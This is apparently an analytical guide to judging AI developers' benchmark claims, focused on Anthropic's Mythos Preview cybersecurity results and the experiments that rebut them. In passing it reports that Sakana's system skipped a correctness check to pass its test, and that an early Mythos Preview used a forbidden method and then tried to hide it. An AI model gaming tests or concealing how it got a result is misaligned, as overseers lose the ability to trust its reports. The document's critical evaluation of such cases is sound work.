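For the Mythos claims about finding and exploiting flaws, 0.5 was a sensible starting probability before adjusting for how well the claims had been checked. Sakana had trusted an automatic test that its system could fool, and Weil had treated problems listed as open as if nobody had solved them. By contrast, Anthropic's paid contractors had checked some of its reports, and developers had already patched the flaws it showcased. Raising the probability to about 0.6 therefore seems fair, although these cases are also compatible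 with 0.3 or 0.8. The claim that Mythos Preview was much better than every other available model had no comparable check, so 0.5 was high enough.

The prediction that other developers would soon catch up deserved a higher starting probability, perhaps 0.8. Outsiders had reproduced GPT-2's results within a year, and even forecasters who expected rapid progress had guessed too low on the security test. Records of real attacks are a better starting point than any of these announcements for the prediction that there would be much more harm.

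How much the width of the range matters depends on a person's action threshold. The official in the earlier example, whose threshold was 0.05, should act whether the starting probability is 0.3 or 0.8. The security manager, whose threshold was 0.6, should change nothing at 0.3 but pull staff off their current work at 0.8, so the manager needs better evidence than a base rate can give.

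## Correct the company's numbers

Readers who could not rerun Anthropic's tests could still adjust its scores for the usual difference between companies' scores and the scores outsiders get for the same models. Two research projects have measured that difference, and their results seem to conflict.

### How large the gap is

Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, with scores from its own tests. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

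| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Epoch AI then divided each difference by the standard error of its own score. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error, and it was between 2 and 3.2 points. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration was rare.

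Each of these comparisons is weak evidence by itself. With a standard error of 2.7 points, a difference has to exceed about 5.3 points to be significant, so a five-point exaggeration would go undetected more than half the time. The eight together are much stronger evidence, with an average difference of 0.7 points. Even if the companies' scores contain as much chance error as Epoch AI's, the 95% interval for that average is about −2 to 3.3, so a general five-point bias on this test is unlikely. Mistral had not published a score, so an outside evaluator's was used, but leaving it out only raises the average to 1.1.

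SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project on the gap between American and Chinese AI, found a larger difference. It combined three databases of test scores: one of companies' own figures, one from an organisation that runs standardised tests, and Epoch AI's, which contains both. A language model matched different names for the same model or benchmark and helped check whether the test conditions were comparable. That left 194 pairs across 15 benchmarks, each with a company's score and an outsider's for the same model.

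The companies' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% interval of 3.51 to 6.55. The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies. If their true gaps were equal, chance would produce a difference at least this large 29% of the time.

The matching may have created some of the gap. SPAR's *How We Built This* lists weaknesses in the project, including its reliance on a single language model as the checker, and mentions an audit that found 27 problems with the method. One was a bias towards the "reasoning" variants of models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If the pipeline ever paired a company's score for a reasoning variant with an outsider's score for a faster one, it would have recorded the difference between variants as exaggeration. SPAR calls the gap "over-reporting", but the outsider may have tested the model badly, and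 the comparison cannot show which score is closer to the truth.

Both projects can still be right, because GPQA Diamond is an unusually simple test. Each question has four possible answers, and testers have little to set up differently. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and other settings for one of OpenAI's open-weight models, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within chance for so few questions. SPAR covered 14 other benchmarks, and more complicated tests leave room for larger gaps. The pair of scores that SPAR uses to illustrate its method comes from GPQA Diamond, and the company's score was only 0.2 points higher. That gap fits Epoch AI's result well, but SPAR describes the pair as typical of the overall average, which cannot be right if that average is 5.0 points.

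Large gaps between company and independent scores have occurred even on GPQA Diamond. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI blamed different settings but could not say which ones, because testers often don't publish them.

SPAR's average is also a poor correction for any single score. The interval of 3.51 to 6.55 describes the uncertainty about the average. If the 194 pairs are roughly independent, that interval implies a standard deviation of about 11 points for individual gaps. Subtracting five points from every company's score will therefore often leave an error of ten points or more. A better correction depends on knowing why the two scores differ.

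### Why scores differ

The harness is often the main reason a company's score differs from an outside one. On the software test SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing the harness alone changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. A company can tune a harness to its own model, while outsiders who want a fair comparison usually put every model in the same one. Both choices are honest, but the tuned harness is better for estimating how much a model can do, and the standard one is better for ranking models.

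Some tests also use a second AI model, for example to play a customer whom the tested model must help. Amazon's technical report *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of simulated customer could change a score by up to 23.7 points.

Outside testers can get lower scores because of how they connect to a model. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on one test between its own interface and the standard one that many testers use. When Epoch AI tested open-weight models through several hosting companies, some hosts returned errors or cut answers short, and Epoch counted the errors as failures. These problems affected newer models more. Some of the gap SPAR measured may therefore come from outsiders' technical problems.

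Scores also depend on the compute budget, meaning how much processing the tester pays for. A model that reasons at length can run out of tokens, the short pieces of text it reads and writes, before it answers. One OpenAI model needed more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA Diamond, and some hosts did not allow that many. Another host ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so low, medium and high all gave the same result.

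The number of attempts can matter even more. Testers write "pass@1" when a model gets one try at each task and "pass@k" when one success in k tries is enough. If a model has a chance p of succeeding on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success is:

> 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds on 20% of single tries would score 83% with eight tries and 97% with sixteen if each try were independent. Real gains are usually smaller, because a model tends to fail the hardest tasks every time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists in its appendix how many attempts security tests allow: one on CyberGym, eight on an Anthropic test, and 12 or 16 on OpenAI's. Sixteen tries may be realistic for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but the result is not comparable to a pass@1 score, which allows only one.

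Two testers may also have used different versions of the same model. Epoch AI noted that some outside tests of Mythos Preview used an early version that was clearly weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April, so people who disagreed about "Mythos" were sometimes talking about different versions.

Benchmarks change too. The owner of Multi-challenge, a test of long conversations, replaced the AI judge and 54 of the questions in February 2026. OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical difficulties. A model that solved 70% of those 477 would score about 67% on all 500 if it failed the other 23. Grading can also be wrong. Anthropic changed some earlier Cybench scores after discovering that it had marked successful solutions as failures. Anthropic (2026) later admitted that, for another test, it had described a grading change that was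 not yet in place when it ran the published tests.

Contamination is harder to correct. A model trained on data that includes the test questions may have memorized the answers. An outsider who repeats the test will get the same inflated score, so neither Epoch AI's comparison nor SPAR's could have detected the problem. Contamination can be unintentional. Chang and colleagues checked the public data they were using for training and found 58 examples that matched test problems, most of them from a 2024 mathematics contest.

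Developers can also lose track of what they trained on. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected its statement that it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 only on the public training puzzles of the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. It had also trained on the public test puzzles. Its corrected chart showed scores on a separate, semi-private set that it had not trained on. Testing on such a set is the best protection against this problem. A developer can also remove suspicious questions and see whether the result changes. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* reports that the company did this for SWE-bench and that the new model's improvement over Opus 4.6 held.

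Models can also game a test, as Sakana's system did when it skipped the check for correct answers. A model that can search the web during a test may find the test's answers there. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, an early version of Mythos Preview got the exact answer to an estimation question by a forbidden method and then tried to hide it. As with contamination, an outsider who repeats a faulty test will probably get the same wrong score, so someone has to read the model's work to catch the problem.

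### Different scores for the same model in 2026

These choices produce different scores even when none of the testers built the model. Chang and colleagues collected published results for open-weight models and found three scores for one version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on a 2025 mathematics contest. Red Hat AI reported 92.92, Nvidia 90.36 and the carmaker Li Auto 89.48. The contest has 30 problems, so the highest and lowest scores differ by about one problem.

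They found a much larger difference for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on Multi-challenge. Nvidia had reported 58.29, but the benchmark owner's leaderboard showed 45.34. The leaderboard used the revised questions and judge, which may explain much of the gap. Nvidia develops competing models and had no obvious reason to inflate this one's score, so the higher number is not good evidence of bias.

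Readers usually cannot find a second score. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 100,000 results and found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had a score from only one party. They also found 181 cases where several organisations had reported on the same metric, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than 5%. They did not allow for chance error, so some of those differences are probably noise.

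The same researchers looked at 180 combinations that both the developer and an outsider had reported. The developers disclosed none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders disclosed only 16.6% of them on average. Chaudhury's audit also found that incomplete test descriptions were a common obstacle to checking claims. A reader who finds two conflicting scores therefore often cannot work out why they differ.

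### OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4

In December 2024, OpenAI said that its new model o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test created by Epoch AI. Most rival models had scored about 2%. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and found that it solved about 10%.

Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, gave two possible reasons for the lower score. OpenAI had tested a pre-release version of the model in December, and the set of problems had changed since then. Either could have lowered the score without anyone lying, but customers still got a model that did much worse than the announcement led them to expect. Subtracting SPAR's five points would have left 20%, twice the later result. Someone who had asked which version OpenAI tested, and whether it would sell that version, would have been closer to the truth.

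OpenAI had also paid for the creation of FrontierMath. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Epoch AI agreed to keep their partnership secret until the o3 announcement, and that OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. The paper argues that such a deal undermines trustworthy testing. The deal was a good reason for suspicion, but the paper does not show that OpenAI broke its promise, and a released model that had memorised the problems should have solved far more than 10% of them.

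The evidence of deliberate exaggeration is better for Llama 4, a family of models that Meta released in 2025. Branford and Kraft quote an interview in which LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the release, said that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

Combining the best scores from different versions of a model can mislead readers even if every score is accurate. Suppose one version scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in conversation, while another scores 60 and 80. A table with the better score from each test shows 80 and 80, but no customer can get a model that does both. Picking the best result also inflates the score when the versions are equally good. If a company tests five such versions, and each score has an independent standard error of 2.7 points, the highest will be about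 three points too high on average.

Epoch AI's comparison would not have alerted anyone to the problem. Of the eight models, Llama 4 Maverick had the largest difference in the company's favour, but it was only 2.8 points and could easily have been chance. One honestly reported score on one test is little evidence of how a company produced its other scores.

### When a company's number is too low

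A company can also underestimate its own model through weak elicitation, for example by using methods that worked for an older model but suit the new one badly. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it warned that prompts written for earlier models could give unexpected results because the new model followed instructions more literally. Reusing an old harness can therefore put a new model at a disadvantage, even though it seems fair.

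Anthropic had made this kind of error with Opus 4.6. It originally reported a CyberGym score of 66.6% for the model, then raised the score to 73.8% in a footnote to the Opus 4.7 launch post, the week after the Mythos announcement. The model was the same, but the company had changed the harness settings to "better elicit cyber capability".

Relying on low scores is particularly risky in tests of dangerous skills, because it may leave banks unprepared for attacks. Risk officials should therefore ask how hard the company tried to get a high score. But a company may also have weakened the skill deliberately. Anthropic said it had experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's security skills during training, and the model got 73.1% on CyberGym, slightly below its predecessor's revised score.

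Underestimating an old model's performance also exaggerates the new model's improvement, even if the new model's score is accurate. SPAR's comparison could not reveal this because it covered scores for one model at a time.

### The CyberGym comparison, corrected

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports Anthropic's original CyberGym scores as 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Opus 4.6, a difference of 16.5 points. How a bias affects that difference depends on whether the bias applied to both models.

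| Assumption | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original scores are right | 83.1 | 66.6 | 16.5 |
| Both are five points too high | 78.1 | 61.6 | 16.5 |
| Only the Mythos Preview score is five points too high | 78.1 | 66.6 | 11.5 |
| Opus 4.6 gets its revised score | 83.1 | 73.8 | 9.3 |

A five-point bias in both scores makes each model look better than it is but doesn't change the difference between them, so a difference between two models that one company tested in the same way is usually more reliable than either score. If the company tuned its harness only for the new model, the bias does not cancel, and correcting for it shrinks the difference to 11.5 points.

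Anthropic's own revision made a bigger change, even though no outsider had shown that the Mythos Preview score was wrong. It cut the difference to 9.3 points, a little over half the original figure. With 1,507 tasks, chance could account for only about three points either way, so Mythos Preview was still clearly ahead.

The footnote did not specify which settings Anthropic had used for Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had already used the new settings, 9.3 points is the fair comparison. If it had used the old settings, Mythos Preview would probably have improved with the new ones too. They eliminated about 22% of Opus 4.6's failures, and the same reduction would raise Mythos Preview's score to about 86.7%, making the difference 12.9 points. A table copied in Natural20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7* shows Mythos Preview's 83.1% beside Opus 4.6's revised 73.8%. Anthropic therefore seems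 to have considered the scores comparable, although that does not prove the settings matched. A range of roughly 9 to 13 points is more reasonable than 16.5.

The correction supports Newport's description of the CyberGym result as incremental progress, but points are a poor measure of improvement when a model is near the top of the scale. Epoch AI estimated that about 5% of the tasks describe the flaw too vaguely for a model to identify it, so the highest realistic score is about 95%. Opus 4.6 scored 21.2 points below that ceiling and Mythos Preview scored 11.9 below it, which means Mythos Preview failed 44% fewer of the achievable tasks. Epoch AI suspected that the true ceiling was lower still, because the instructions do not make it clear that the model has to use the particular flaw described. Leading models could crash more than 95% of the programs if any flaw counted, so some of the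 remaining failures may be successful attacks on the wrong flaw.

In the Firefox result, the gap between 181 exploits and two is too large to be explained by a bias of a few points, but the count makes Mythos Preview's successes look more varied than they were. Anthropic's system card describes a formal version of the experiment, with 50 groups of known crashes and five attempts at each. Almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two and repeated the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Overall, it could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, and only unreliably. The result is strong evidence that Mythos Preview was more reliable at this work, though it did not find 181 separate ways into the browser.

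Comparisons with other companies' models need more caution, because the biases are less likely to cancel. According to R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026), Mythos Preview beat the best published competitor in 17 of 18 rows of Anthropic's results, with a median lead of 13.1 points in those rows. Anthropic had run Mythos Preview in its own harness and taken its rivals' scores from their publications. Different harnesses could easily explain the lead in one row, but they are a less convincing explanation for 17 unless Anthropic's methods were consistently more generous.

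### A checklist for reading a company's table

The order matters, because a problem in an early step can make the later ones pointless.

1. **Identify the model.** Check that every score belongs to the same version and that this is the version people can use. If it is a pre-release model, treat the scores as a forecast for the released one.

2. **Match the tests.** Look for the benchmark's version, the number of tasks and the method of grading. Leave out any row in which the models took different tests.

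3. **Match the effort.** Compare the harness, the token limit, the thinking effort and the number of attempts. Do not compare a pass@1 score with a pass@16 score. If the company does not disclose the settings, assume that it tuned them for its newest model.

4. **Look for corrections.** Read the footnotes, the document's list of changes and the company's next few announcements. The revised score for Opus 4.6 appeared in the launch post for a different model.

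5. **Ask whether the model could have known or stolen the answers.** Give more weight to private or recently written questions, and to tests in which someone read the model's work. An outsider's matching score does not rule out either problem.

6. **Estimate the chance error.** For a score s, written as a fraction, on n tasks with one attempt each, the standard error is about √(s(1 − s)/n). It is one point for Mythos Preview on CyberGym and 1.6 points on GPQA Diamond, where the model's published lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro was 94.5% to 94.3%. That lead is less than one question.

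7. **Replace the company's score if you can.** Use an outsider's result if the outsider tested the same version with adequate settings. Otherwise, five points is a reasonable first deduction for a complicated test, and one point or none for a simple multiple-choice test.

8. **Recalculate the difference between the models.** Try a bias in both scores, a bias only in the new model's score, and a better score for the old model. Near the top of the scale, compare failures as well as successes. If the company's conclusion survives only one of these assumptions, ask for evidence that the assumption is true.

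## Check whether the sceptics' counter-evidence tests the same claim

The sceptics' experiments need the same scrutiny as Anthropic's scores. A rebuttal can be accurate but test a different claim, for example if the models get an easier task than the one Mythos Preview did. Aisle's test of small models, which many sceptics cited, had this problem.

### What Aisle gave the small models

The flaws Anthropic showcased in FreeBSD and OpenBSD were each in one function, a short named block of code, inside a very large operating system. The eight small models, one of which cost only $0.11 per million tokens, detected the FreeBSD flaw after Aisle had cut out the faulty function for them and explained which of its inputs came from the network.

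The OpenBSD flaw was subtler. Aisle's prompt pointed the models to the arithmetic central to the flaw, but even with this hint, only GPT-OSS-120B found the whole flaw. Kimi K2 found part of it, and Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, labelled the OpenBSD code robust.

None of the models had to search for the faulty function, which makes the task much easier. Suppose a model always flags the faulty function when it sees it, but also flags one sound function in ten. It would get full marks on Aisle's test, but in an operating system with 100,000 functions it would flag about 10,000 sound functions along with the faulty one. False alarms were a realistic worry, because when Aisle gave six models the corrected FreeBSD function, they still reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs.

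Aisle's test is also weak evidence about building exploits. The models described how an attack might work, but they had no tools to build or run one. None proposed the method Mythos Preview used to get around the hardest obstacle. Several suggested alternatives, but Aisle did not test them.

Aisle acknowledged most of this. It called the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search, and wrote that Mythos was almost certainly capable "to an outstanding degree". It complained that Anthropic had exaggerated how exclusive the capability was.

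Other people made the result sound stronger. A forum post quoted Aisle's summary under the title *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, although Aisle had told the models where to look. The Decoder's headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles as small open models*, was similarly sweeping, though the article reported the mixed OpenBSD results. Aisle also strengthened its own wording, from saying in April that the models had recovered "much of the same analysis" to saying on a later marketing page that most of them "recovered the same analysis".

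### The same flaws without the hints

Ten days after Anthropic's announcement, Semgrep, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, published *Needles and haystacks* (2026), which tested how much the hints had helped. Semgrep's researchers gave five models, including Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the whole file that contained each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight tries per file, and none of the 80 runs produced a fully correct answer.

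Some runs came close. GPT-5.4 twice named the right FreeBSD function and explained part of the problem. Opus 4.6 reached that function in seven of eight runs, but only after blaming something else. The best answer on the OpenBSD file came from one run of the open-weight model Qwen 3.6-plus, which named the right function and described two of the flaw's three parts.

The models did far better when Semgrep gave them only the faulty function. Opus 4.6 then identified at least two of the three parts of the OpenBSD flaw every time, and the three leading commercial models recognised the FreeBSD flaw in every run. Both halves of the experiment used the same models and flaws, so the improvement shows how much it helps to know where to look.

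Anthropic's defenders also exaggerated this result. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, the models "still mostly failed" after Semgrep pointed them to the right function. Semgrep's score tables do not support that for the FreeBSD flaw, and most of the models were partly right on the OpenBSD flaw.

Semgrep did not run Mythos Preview, and it had a much smaller budget than Anthropic, which spent almost $20,000 searching OpenBSD. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a flaw in each run, it will miss the flaw in all eight runs 92% of the time, but will almost certainly find it at least once in a thousand runs. So although Semgrep's experiment is good evidence that Aisle's hints mattered, it does not show that older models would have failed with Anthropic's budget.

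### Aisle's scanner and its false alarms

Aisle then removed most of the hints. In *System Over Model*, Fort described a simple program that goes through every file in a project. A cheap model writes a briefing on each file, looks for flaws and then reviews its own reports in several rounds. Fort tried the program with six models on the file that contained the FreeBSD flaw. The models detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and, on the corrected file, did not report it in 17 of 18 runs.

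This test was a much better answer to Anthropic than the first, because nobody told the models which function to examine. But Fort tuned the prompts for memory errors, the broad category that includes the FreeBSD flaw, after Anthropic had published that flaw. He also reported no similar success with the OpenBSD flaw. Anthropic had called the FreeBSD flaw relatively straightforward and the OpenBSD one subtle.

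Fort next scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of reports passed the program's review, but he looked closely at only the 30 to 40 that ranked highest. Some were real bugs. A FreeBSD developer quickly confirmed one, and the project's security team began investigating another that was about 26 years old. The model fees for all the experiments were less than $100. Fort did not say how many of the hundreds of reports were false.

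An independent researcher, clearbluejar, got a better idea of that number in *System Over Model, Tested* by running Aisle's program on about 50 files around the FreeBSD flaw. The test used two open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card, and both runs missed the flaw. One model described a safety check that was not in the code. The other explained the flaw correctly in one round of review but gave uncertain answers in the other two, so the program dropped the report.

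When clearbluejar repeated the failed steps, the first model caught the flaw in all 17 scans of the file, and the second kept it in 11 of 14 reviews. Anyone who had stopped after one run would have wrongly concluded that the models were not good enough.

Repetition did not solve the problem of false alarms. The program marked 30 findings from the first run as valid. clearbluejar checked them all and found one real defect, which was not the flaw he was looking for. About 3% of the reported flaws were therefore real, a share that people in this dispute call the true-positive rate and statisticians call precision.

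A model with low fees can still be expensive to use if most of its reports are false, because people have to check them. Clearbluejar's model fees came to about $12 in total. If a skilled reviewer costs $100 an hour and needs an hour for each report, checking the 30 findings costs $3,000 and yields one defect. A model that costs $500 to run and produces two reports, one of them real, would be far cheaper overall.

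Better software can reduce this problem. clearbluejar added a step that asked the same model whether an attacker could actually reach each supposed flaw. The step cut the 30 findings to five, and in a separate check it kept the known FreeBSD flaw all five times. That supports Aisle's argument that the system around a model matters a great deal. clearbluejar teaches a paid course on building such systems, but he published the code and the results.

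In June, Fort went further in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, claiming that Aisle matched Mythos at finding flaws, though not at writing exploits. Part of his evidence was that FreeBSD's recent advisories credited Aisle and Anthropic with three flaws each. This shows that Aisle could find real flaws in code that Anthropic had already searched. It doesn't show that the two systems are equally good, because the companies did not search with the same staff, time or money, and most of Anthropic's findings were still secret.

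### One flaw in cURL and 271 in Firefox

In May, two software projects reported what happened when Mythos Preview searched their code. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of cURL, accepted an offer of access to the model but never received access, and someone else ran the scan for him. The model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that his team accepted one, of low severity, and found that three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. He concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing".

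Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had a very different experience. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reported 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs, all fixed in a single release, and about a third of another 111 that Mozilla discovered internally. In total, it found nearly three-quarters of the bugs fixed that month.

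The two results are easier to reconcile once you know whether older AI tools had already scanned the code. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Older tools can find 60 of them, and a new model can find those 60 and 20 more. If nobody has scanned the program before, the new model finds 80 flaws and looks very impressive. If developers have already used the older tools and fixed those 60 flaws, the new model finds only 20 and looks much less impressive, even though it finds the same 20 flaws that older tools would miss in both cases.

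cURL was close to the second situation. Over the previous eight to ten months, AI tools from Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes, including probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg acknowledged that the first tools had easier flaws to find. His result is therefore a fairly direct test of whether Mythos Preview could find what other tools had missed, which is part of claim 4, and the model did poorly.

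However, the popular explanation that cURL had almost no flaws left turned out to be wrong. Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* reported in late May that the project already had a record 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release. In October, Stenberg (2026) announced a release that would fix one high-severity flaw and 21 lesser ones. Some of these may have entered the code after the scan, but Mythos Preview probably missed many that were there, which counts against it. But nobody published the scan's budget, and it was a single scan, whereas many outside researchers could keep trying different tools and prompts.

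Firefox was somewhere between the two situations. Mozilla had already built a harness and used it with Opus 4.6 to find what it called an impressive number of previously unknown flaws. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) described more than a dozen confirmed security issues from work with Anthropic's researchers, and dozens more that Mozilla's staff found afterwards. Monthly fixes had risen to 60 to 70 in February and March, before the April jump.

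Mozilla wrote that better models improved every stage of its process, but did not report how many of the 271 flaws Opus 4.6 would have found with the same computing budget. The harness had also improved, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. The result is excellent evidence for claim 1, that Mythos Preview finds unknown flaws, but only moderate evidence that it is much better at this than other models. Epoch AI saw the same difficulty in records from 21 organisations, where reports of serious flaws in May were 262% above the 2025 level. A better model could explain the rise, but so could the large increase in spending on searches.

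Firefox also has far more code than cURL, which has about 176,000 lines. If a project had 100 times as much code as cURL and the same density of findable flaws, a scan that found one flaw in cURL would find about 100 there. The difference in size could therefore explain most of the gap between one flaw in cURL and 271 in Firefox.

The projects also counted flaws differently, with cURL's team being stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, but it bases that rating on the kind of crash and usually does not build an exploit to check. The figure therefore cannot support claim 2, about working exploits.

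cURL's strictness had a large effect in November, when an Anthropic scanning service sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reported that his team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and rejected the other four. The true-positive rate was 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if any real bug does. The team had recently raised its threshold, and Stenberg did not know which model Anthropic had used, so these figures cannot be added to the Mythos Preview result.

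### Mythos Preview against GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview at attacking software, claim 4 was wrong, or at least soon out of date. Two outside tests compared the models directly.

Anthropic invited XBOW, which sells automated attack tests for websites, to try Mythos Preview early. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes a benchmark of web applications with known flaws. A model passes only if, within 80 actions, it finds a flaw and proves that the flaw can be exploited. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the source code. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller.

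XBOW expected Mythos Preview to cost five times as much as an Opus model. When Ziegler compared the models at equal estimated cost, Mythos Preview was no longer the best, because a cheaper model could run for longer on the same budget. He also found that Mythos Preview overstated the practical importance of its findings. He concluded that the model needed a good harness and access to the live site, both of which XBOW sells, though he did measure a larger drop in performance from losing access to the site than from losing the source code.

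*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) showed the clearest difference between the two models. The researchers gave nine models 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Each model received a description of the flaw and the developers' fix, and had up to 300 turns to build an exploit. The researchers used fixed software checks, not an AI judge, to record how far it got, and counted the best of three attempts at each flaw.

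| Stage reached, out of 41 flaws | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside V8 | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Got past V8's internal sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choice | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost per attempt | $203.93 | $51.40 | $29.56 |

GPT-5.5 did complete one exploit when Lee and Brumley ran it through Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. No other public model completed any.

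The models had the same number of turns, but the spending on them differed. An attempt through Codex cost about $10, so the price of one Mythos Preview attempt would have covered about 20. Nobody knows how many flaws GPT-5.5 would have exploited with that many tries. Its one success was on a flaw it had almost exploited in the standard harness, which suggests that many of the extra successes would have been repeats. Lee and Brumley also found that failed attempts did not usually run out of turns, so the weaker models probably needed more than extra turns.

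This test partly addresses Marcus's objection that Anthropic had switched off the sandbox in its Firefox experiment, because Lee and Brumley kept V8's own defences on. But the models did not have to escape the browser's outer sandbox, which separates a web page from the rest of the computer, and they started with a known flaw. The result is strong evidence for claim 2 and for the part of claim 4 about exploits, but the experiment did not test whether the models could find new flaws. Lee and Brumley had access to Mythos Preview under an agreement with Anthropic and published transcripts only for the public models, so outsiders can check GPT-5.5's failures more easily than Mythos Preview's successes.

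### Why other benchmarks showed a tie

Other comparisons made the two models look almost equal. *How OpenAI's recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic's gated Claude Mythos* (Buntz, 2026) listed CyberGym scores of 83% for Mythos Preview and 81.8% for GPT-5.5. *How good is Mythos?*, a post on the blog Point Estimate, argued that the models were tied on all the UK AI Security Institute's tests. It also found that Mythos Preview's score on a Microsoft security benchmark was almost exactly on the existing trend.

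Many of these tests measured something else. In CyberGym, a model has to trigger a known flaw, which is only the second stage in Lee and Brumley's test. The gap between the models at that stage was 37 to 27, and it grew at the later stages. Microsoft's benchmark tests defence, by having models write rules for detecting attacks. A model could be much better at building exploits without doing much better at either task.

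Some tests were also so easy that they couldn't separate the best models, and some early comparisons used the earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks, most about exploits, into a single index. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. The index supports a large advance in developing exploits, though the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain. Epoch AI thought the model's advantage in finding flaws was much less clear, and probably came more from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

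A later test fits that view. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* tested how well models find a common type of website flaw that lets one user open another user's records. Of 17 setups, Mythos came fifth for its true-positive rate, at 80%, but fifteenth for the share of flaws it found, at 13.9%. Claude Opus 5 found 38.2%, and its true-positive rate was only 3.5 points lower. Some models that beat Mythos came out after April, so their results are better evidence for claim 6, that others would soon catch up, than against claim 4.

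### What a rebuttal has to match

A matched-conditions test is a comparison in which every model gets the same task, hints, tools, budget and scoring. Few rebuttals meet that standard, but a reader can ask five questions to see how far short one falls:

- **Task:** Did the models have to search for a flaw, recognise one or exploit one, and did the original claim concern the same thing?
- **Hints:** Did every model start with the same information, including where to look?
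- **Budget:** Did every model get the same number of attempts, and what would the result be at equal cost?
- **False alarms:** How many reports were wrong, who checked them, and what counted as a real flaw?
- **Interests:** What do the testers sell, and who gave them access?

A result from a mismatched test can still be useful, and it is more convincing when the test favoured the side that lost. Aisle's hints favoured the small models, so their failures on the OpenBSD flaw are better evidence than their successes on the FreeBSD one. Similarly, having only eight tries put Semgrep's models at a disadvantage, so GPT-5.4's two near misses deserve some weight.

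| Result | Main mismatch | Interest | Bearing on the six claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle: isolated functions | Models told where to look | Sells a rival system | Barely tests claim 4 |
| Semgrep: whole files | Few tries; no Mythos Preview | Sells code scanning | Weak support for claim 4 on finding flaws |
| Fort and clearbluejar: automated scanner | Prompts written after the flaw was public | Rival system; paid course | Against claim 4 on finding simple flaws |
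| Stenberg: cURL | One scan, after months of other scans | None apparent | Against claim 4 on finding flaws |
| Mozilla: Firefox | Harness and effort grew too | Early access | Strong support for claim 1 |
| Ziegler: web applications | Equal actions, unequal cost | Sells a harness; early access | Supports claims 1 and 2; mixed on claim 4 |
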